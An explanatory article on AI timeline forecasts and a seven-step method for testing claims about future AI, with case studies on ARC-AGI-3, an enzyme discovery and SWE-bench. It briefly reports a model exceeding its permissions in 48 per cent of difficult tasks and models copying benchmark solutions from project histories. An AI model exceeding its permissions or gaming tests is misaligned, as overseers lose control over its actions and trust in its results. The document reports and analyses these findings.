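Other groups expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about AGI in April and May, and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It used a demanding definition of AGI, a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. If it arrives by then, their median date is 2050, and that of a group of superforecasters is 2047. The experts' figures imply only about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, so their unconditional median falls after that year.

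In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Metaculus is a website that combines its users' predictions, and its figures in the table are from July 2026.

| Source | Milestone | Central forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI researchers that a company would prefer to any human team | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
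| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI, which passes a few set tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | General AI, which must also direct a robot that assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (if before 2100) |
| AI Impacts | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
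| AI Impacts | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 2116 |

None of these milestones is as demanding as the DeepMind report's definition of superintelligence.

### How much depends on definitions

Forecasts can depend heavily on how a question is worded. In the AI Impacts survey, the questions about tasks and those about occupations describe nearly the same situation, since an occupation consists of tasks, but the answers differ by 69 years. So the survey is better evidence that researchers had no settled view than that either date is right. It also predates most of the progress that METR has measured.

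Forecasts for a single skill can also vary widely with the success rate required. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time on software tasks that would take a person years to decades, if the tasks are easy to check and need few new ideas. For a 90% success rate, the predicted task length falls to hours or days.

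But the largest gap in the table, about 20 years between central dates, probably comes mostly from a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve. Definitions do not explain it, because being better than top experts at virtually all tasks is about as demanding as outperforming the 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation. Some of the gap may come from timing, because the panel answered six months before METR's report, and some from having to wait until most of the panel agrees. The Forecasting Research Institute itself says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

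Forecasts are also hard to compare when they assume different conditions. The AI Futures Project now assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Suppose someone on that assumption gives a 60 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, but also gives a 30 per cent chance that governments or companies will slow development enough to prevent it. Their overall forecast is then 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent.

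### Starting probabilities and inside evidence

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how improbable a rapid transformation is before considering evidence specific to AI. Williams argues for scepticism on the general ground that extraordinary events are rare and claims about them need strong evidence.

A forecast based on past frequency depends on what the forecaster counts. Agriculture and the Industrial Revolution are perhaps the only two comparable changes in the last 10,000 years, which suggests a chance of about 0.1 per cent in any five-year period. Someone who thinks that human-level AI would bring about such a change might instead count the years of AI research, which began in 1956 and has not reached that goal in 70 years. Laplace's rule, a standard formula for events that have not happened yet, then gives a chance of 5/76, or 6.6 per cent, for the next five years.

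Evidence then changes these starting probabilities. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a claim by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the developments of 2026 were 20 times more likely in a world about to be transformed than in one that was not, the 0.1 per cent would become 2 per cent, and the 6.6 per cent would become 59 per cent. Two people who agree about the evidence could therefore still disagree about what to expect, because they started with different probabilities.

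They may also disagree about the factor of 20. By itself, the faster progress at Anthropic supports only a modest factor, because a one-time speedup would look the same so far. AI's successes in mathematics are stronger evidence against the claim that current methods could not produce them than against the prediction that AI systems will be strong but uneven.

Only some claims warrant a low starting probability. In the backtests, cost trends usually continued for years, so expecting AI to keep improving at roughly its present rate until 2028 doesn't require extraordinary evidence. An intelligence explosion would depart from the trend, and the backtests don't support expecting one.

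### Who makes the forecasts

Farmer and Lafond list vested interests and herding among the reasons to distrust expert forecasts in general. AI executives raise money more easily when investors expect superintelligence soon, safety researchers have more influence when the danger seems close, and critics can build an audience by calling it all hype.

Selection may matter more than dishonesty. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to work in the field, study AI timelines and publish forecasts. The AI Impacts survey reduces this problem by contacting conference authors whether or not they are interested in timelines, but only about 15 per cent replied.

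Forecasters can also bias a model unintentionally. In August the AI Futures Project acknowledged that its members might have chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first. Lifland tries to correct for this by making his forecasts later than his models suggest. This worked for the model behind *AI 2027*. The model put the arrival of a superhuman coder in December 2028, but his own median was 2030, which he still thought more realistic in August 2026. He made a smaller adjustment of the same kind that month, but METR's report in November surprised him in the opposite direction, toward earlier dates.

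## How can a reader test a claim about what future AI will do?

A reader can test claims about future AI by examining them one at a time, in seven steps. This works better than picking an expert to trust, because forecasters with good records still disagree by decades about AI.

### Make the claim testable

A reader can first restate the claim so that it could turn out false. "AI will soon do scientists' work" can't be shown false, because it leaves open which work, how well and by when. A testable version specifies a task, a standard, a judge and a date. For example, suppose an AI agent is given the main question of an unpublished AI paper and six days to write its own paper without human help. The claim could be that by the end of 2028, expert reviewers who don't know that a machine wrote the papers will accept at least ten out of 20 produced this way. This is narrower than the original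 claim, and the person who made it may object, but they should then be able to say what test they would accept instead.

The second step is to split the claim into parts, because people tend to judge a claim by its most impressive part. To write an acceptable paper, the agent has to choose a promising approach, run experiments, notice when the approach is failing, and explain the results. Evidence that agents write excellent code mainly supports the part about running experiments. The least likely part is the one to investigate first, since the whole claim can't be more likely than that part.

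### Find the source and grade the evidence

The third step is to find the primary source and ask what its author gains from the claim. Details get lost as a claim passes from one article to the next. In September many outlets compared GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made of unfamiliar puzzle games, with 7.8 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the scores came from different test set-ups, and admits that TNW had made the same comparison. The foundation that runs the benchmark had published Astra's results for both set-ups side by side. An author who gains from a claim may still be right, but the reader has good reason to look for results that the author left out.

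The fourth step is to place the evidence on a ladder, because a claim can sound just as confident without support as with it. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI built the test, ran it and chose to publish the result, so it belongs on the second level.

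| Level | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | Someone will say it in public | Alexandr Wang's "Superintelligence is arriving" |
| Company's own test | A result and a method | OpenAI's test of whether Astra exceeds its permissions |
| Independent test | A tester with less to gain | Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Replication | Other people get the same result | The repeated computer checks of the Riemann proof |
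| Routine use | It works on tasks that nobody selected for a test | Biologists' use of AlphaFold |

We use the ladder to grade how sure we can be of a result, so a very reliable result can still concern a narrow task. Some evidence falls between two levels. For instance, METR's assessment of Anthropic was independent, but the public can't check the redacted parts.

### Check the test conditions

The fifth step is to check the conditions of the test, because a score depends on the harness, the software that supplies the model's tools and memory, as well as on the model itself. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on one game with a harness that people had built by hand for it, but 0 on an unfamiliar game.

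The number of agents and their ability to share what they learn also matter. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) found that a team of agents that exchanged notes did as well on ARC-AGI-3 as four times as many agents working separately. Separate agents could do better when compute was short or progress was hard to measure.

A good result may also depend on the problem tested. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude looked for ways for a weak AI model to train a stronger one. A score of 0 meant the stronger model did no better than the weak one, and 1 meant it reached its full ability. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the copies of Claude reached 0.97 in another five. But these experiments used small models, and when Anthropic tried the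 winning method on one of its commercial models, it found no statistically significant improvement.

A rate means little without the number of attempts. If a model never fails in 50 attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent.

### Name the trend, the bottleneck and a probability

The sixth step is to name the trend the claim relies on and the bottleneck that could stop it, so that people can argue about something measurable. In the research paper example, the trend is that agents are completing longer tasks, which METR measured mostly on tasks that a program can check. The likely bottleneck is judgment about which ideas are worth pursuing, where METR found agents to be weaker. Someone who expects the claim to come true should explain why agents' judgment will improve quickly enough, and someone who doubts it should explain what will hold their judgment back.

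The seventh step is to state a probability and write down in advance what would change it. Words such as "could" fit any outcome, and surprises are easy to explain away. A reader might give the claim about research papers a 40 per cent chance, and plan to raise this to 65 per cent if reviewers accept at least three of the first ten papers in a 2027 trial and lower it to 15 per cent otherwise. These numbers are consistent only if the reader thinks the two results are equally likely, because the average of the possible later estimates, weighted by their likelihood, must equal the present one.

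Once the outcome is known, the reader can calculate a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the claim came true, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 40 per cent scores 0.36 if the claim comes true and 0.16 if it doesn't. A single score is mostly luck, so it is more informative to average the scores of many forecasts. Someone who knows nothing can score 0.25 by always answering 50 per cent, so a forecaster whose average is higher has done worse than that.

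### Does GPT-6 Astra saturate ARC-AGI-3?

OpenAI says Astra saturates ARC-AGI-3, with a score of 99.9 per cent. The testable claim is that Astra scores so close to the maximum that the benchmark can no longer distinguish it from a better model.

Each ARC-AGI-3 game starts without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. When the benchmark came out in March, a completed level earned

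(human actions ÷ AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. If a person needed 10 actions and the AI 100, the AI earned 1 per cent. No leading model reached even 1 per cent overall.

The evidence for OpenAI's claim is an independent test. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, ran Astra on games that it keeps off the public site, with two harnesses and six levels of reasoning effort. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results, four of which are in this table:

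| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

On the Standard harness, only the notes the model saves carry over from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. The choice of harness made a very large difference to the score. OpenAI advertised the best of the six Adapter scores, but this made little difference because the worst was 96.7 per cent.

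There are good arguments for both harnesses. ARC Prize uses the Standard one to compare different companies' models under the same conditions, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued for using such features. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet replied that general settings open to all customers are fair if the developer reports the settings and the cost. He still ruled out harnesses made specially for the benchmark.

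A fair comparison between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol needs similar set-ups, and the two that meet this condition show very fast progress. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra 62.7. With OpenAI's features, Sol scored 38.3 per cent and Astra 99.9, although OpenAI measured the 38.3 itself. That score is almost five times 7.8, but OpenAI reports a tripling in its title, so the two Sol scores may come from different sets of games.

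OpenAI's claim is therefore true when Astra has OpenAI's memory features but not when it has only its own notes. Neither result shows that Astra is an AGI, and ARC Prize doesn't claim it is. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much real work lacks.

### Did Claude discover an enzyme system?

According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Amodei wrote that the system might be a new mechanism for editing genes. These statements make four claims: that the system exists, that it was unknown, that Claude found it on its own, and that it could be useful.

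The first claim has the best support. Anthropic had about 950 agents spend 21 hours searching a huge genetic database for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent noticed a repeating stretch of DNA beside the gene for such an enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in Anthropic's own paper, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, that the repeats produce large amounts of RNA during an infection.

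Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) quotes another scientist who had long known of the Copenhagen work. The earlier work weakens Anthropic's claim to a new discovery, but the system is more likely to be real now that two groups have described it. Mestre hasn't published his findings, and Anthropic's paper had not been peer reviewed.

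According to Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito*, a 2021 study had already described part of the system: an enzyme of this type in one giant virus and a stretch of DNA next to it. Anthropic's contribution was to recognize the repeats and connect them with the enzyme and a third component. Mestre says his group had made that connection more than a year earlier, so it was not new to specialists, though it may have been new to the published literature.

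Whether Claude found the system on its own is the hardest part to judge. Mestre had used Claude for years and had shown it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the system. According to The Irish Times, Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them. Mestre accepts that he can't show Anthropic took his work. He thinks it more likely that the word "autonomous" understates how much people guided the search. The scientists chose the type of enzyme and supplied five examples, and four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Yoon and colleagues answer that their records show Claude spotting the repeats by reading the DNA directly. An outside reviewer with access to the prompts, those records and the training data could probably settle the matter.

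Both sides have something to gain. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and Mestre wants credit for years of work and is a co-inventor on a patent application covering the enzymes.

Nobody has shown that the system can edit genes, and Anthropic itself describes the system's function as "still unknown". The finding is still impressive unless Mestre's drafts somehow guided the search. Within a day, AI agents found a real pattern in an enormous database, and specialists had considered that pattern worth years of study.

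### What do SWE-bench scores still show?

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects, and a model solves a problem if its fix passes a set of tests. A score of 81 per cent seems to mean that a model can fix 81 per cent of real software bugs.

In February OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended that developers stop using this coding benchmark. OpenAI had audited the 138 problems that models failed most often and found that at least 82 of them (59.4 per cent) had tests that reject correct solutions. If no model could pass any of those 82 honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84 per cent. OpenAI reports that the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. Some of this apparent slowdown in AI may have come from the benchmark running out of problems that models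 could fairly solve. That may also partly explain why the forecasters who expected 88 per cent by the end of 2025 were too high.

The audit also found that scores were inflated because the models' training data included some of the problems and solutions. A model may even pass a faulty test by reproducing a memorized answer that the test expects. Adding a few points therefore wouldn't correct the scores.

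OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. A separate audit of the whole set, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable, some because the tests require exact names that the solver would have to guess. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

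There is reason to be careful with OpenAI's audits, because AI companies benefit when people blame the test for a low score. But OpenAI had to retract its own recommendation, and someone else also found many faulty tasks. It is therefore well established that the test has serious faults, though their exact number is uncertain.

Large differences in scores are still informative. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33 per cent of SWE-bench Verified when the benchmark appeared in August 2024. Faulty tests can't explain the rise from 33 to 81 per cent, though memorized solutions may explain part of it. A difference of two or three points between leading models means very little, and no score measures what share of a programmer's work AI can do.

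### Two sceptical claims

ARC Prize made a sceptical prediction that failed. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, it expected that an AI would need many more actions than a person, even when it solved a game. This was a good prediction because it could turn out false, and the scores below 1 per cent in March seemed to support it.

By September, Astra with the Provider Adapter was using fewer actions than the median tested person on 96 per cent of levels, and on average about half as many. That median counts only people who completed the level, so it is an easier standard than the one The Decoder described in March, which was the second-best of ten first-time players. But the result is enough to refute the prediction. ARC Prize now says that brute-force programs still waste actions, whereas a leading model generally plays about as efficiently as people once it has understood a game. The March scores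 were accurate for the models tested then, but they did not identify a lasting obstacle.

A narrower sceptical claim has held so far. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which agents were given the main questions from two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and six days to write their own. The original authors reviewed both of the agents' papers and clearly rejected them. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but quickly dropped them because of results from poor or artificial data. They also left more than half of their budget for using AI models unspent, and they responded to criticism mostly by adding caveats.

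Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The result also suits the newsletter that published it, which is named after Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI will change the world slowly. However, in METR's November tests, researchers found none of the models' designs for new evaluations useful, which supports the claim. The word "yet" is important because the evidence supports a claim about the agents of 2026, and ARC Prize's experience is a reason for caution about extending it to those of 2028.

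### How to combine the parts

After splitting a claim, the reader has to put the parts back together. The chance that A and B are both true is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

where P(B | A) is the chance of B if A is true. People often multiply by the plain chance of B instead, which is correct only if the two are independent. If A makes B more likely, that gives a result that is too low.

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. He gave Trump a 50 per cent chance at each stage, which multiplied to about 2 per cent overall, and Trump won the nomination. One outcome doesn't prove the estimate was bad. But a candidate who survives the early stages is probably stronger than he seemed, so Silver should have given the later stages higher chances. With 50 per cent for the first stage and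 80 per cent for each of the other five, the overall chance is about 16 per cent.

Splitting a claim into too many parts also makes the estimate too low, because people hesitate to call anything almost certain. Suppose each part has a 98 per cent chance if the earlier parts are true, but a cautious reader says 93. Multiplying the chances gives the reader 75 per cent instead of the correct 92 for four parts, and 23 per cent instead of 67 for 20 parts. A list of stages can also leave out other routes to the same result. It is therefore better to use only a few parts, estimate the whole claim directly as well, and find out why if the two estimates differ widely.

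The same method works for the four claims about a superintelligence with global digital reach. The table gives the chance that a single AI system will satisfy each claim by the end of 2035. The numbers are illustrative, not a forecast.

| Claim | Strong version | Weak version by itself | Weak version if the claims above it are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | 0%: it can't beat a careful player at noughts and crosses | 40% | 40% |
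| Data access | 0%: it can't hold all the data | 99% | 99% |
| Reach of action | 0%: some devices have no connection | 70% | 90% |
| Speed | 0%: signals take time | 80% | 95% |
| All four | 0% | 22% if independent | 34% |

Treating the claims as independent gives 22 per cent for the weak version. The last column gives 34 per cent because the claims support one another.

The total depends mostly on the chance of general ability. Lowering that chance to 10 per cent, while keeping the other numbers in the last column, reduces the total from 34 per cent to about 8, and raising it to 80 per cent increases the total to 68. Setting the other three chances to 100 per cent instead would increase the total only to 40.
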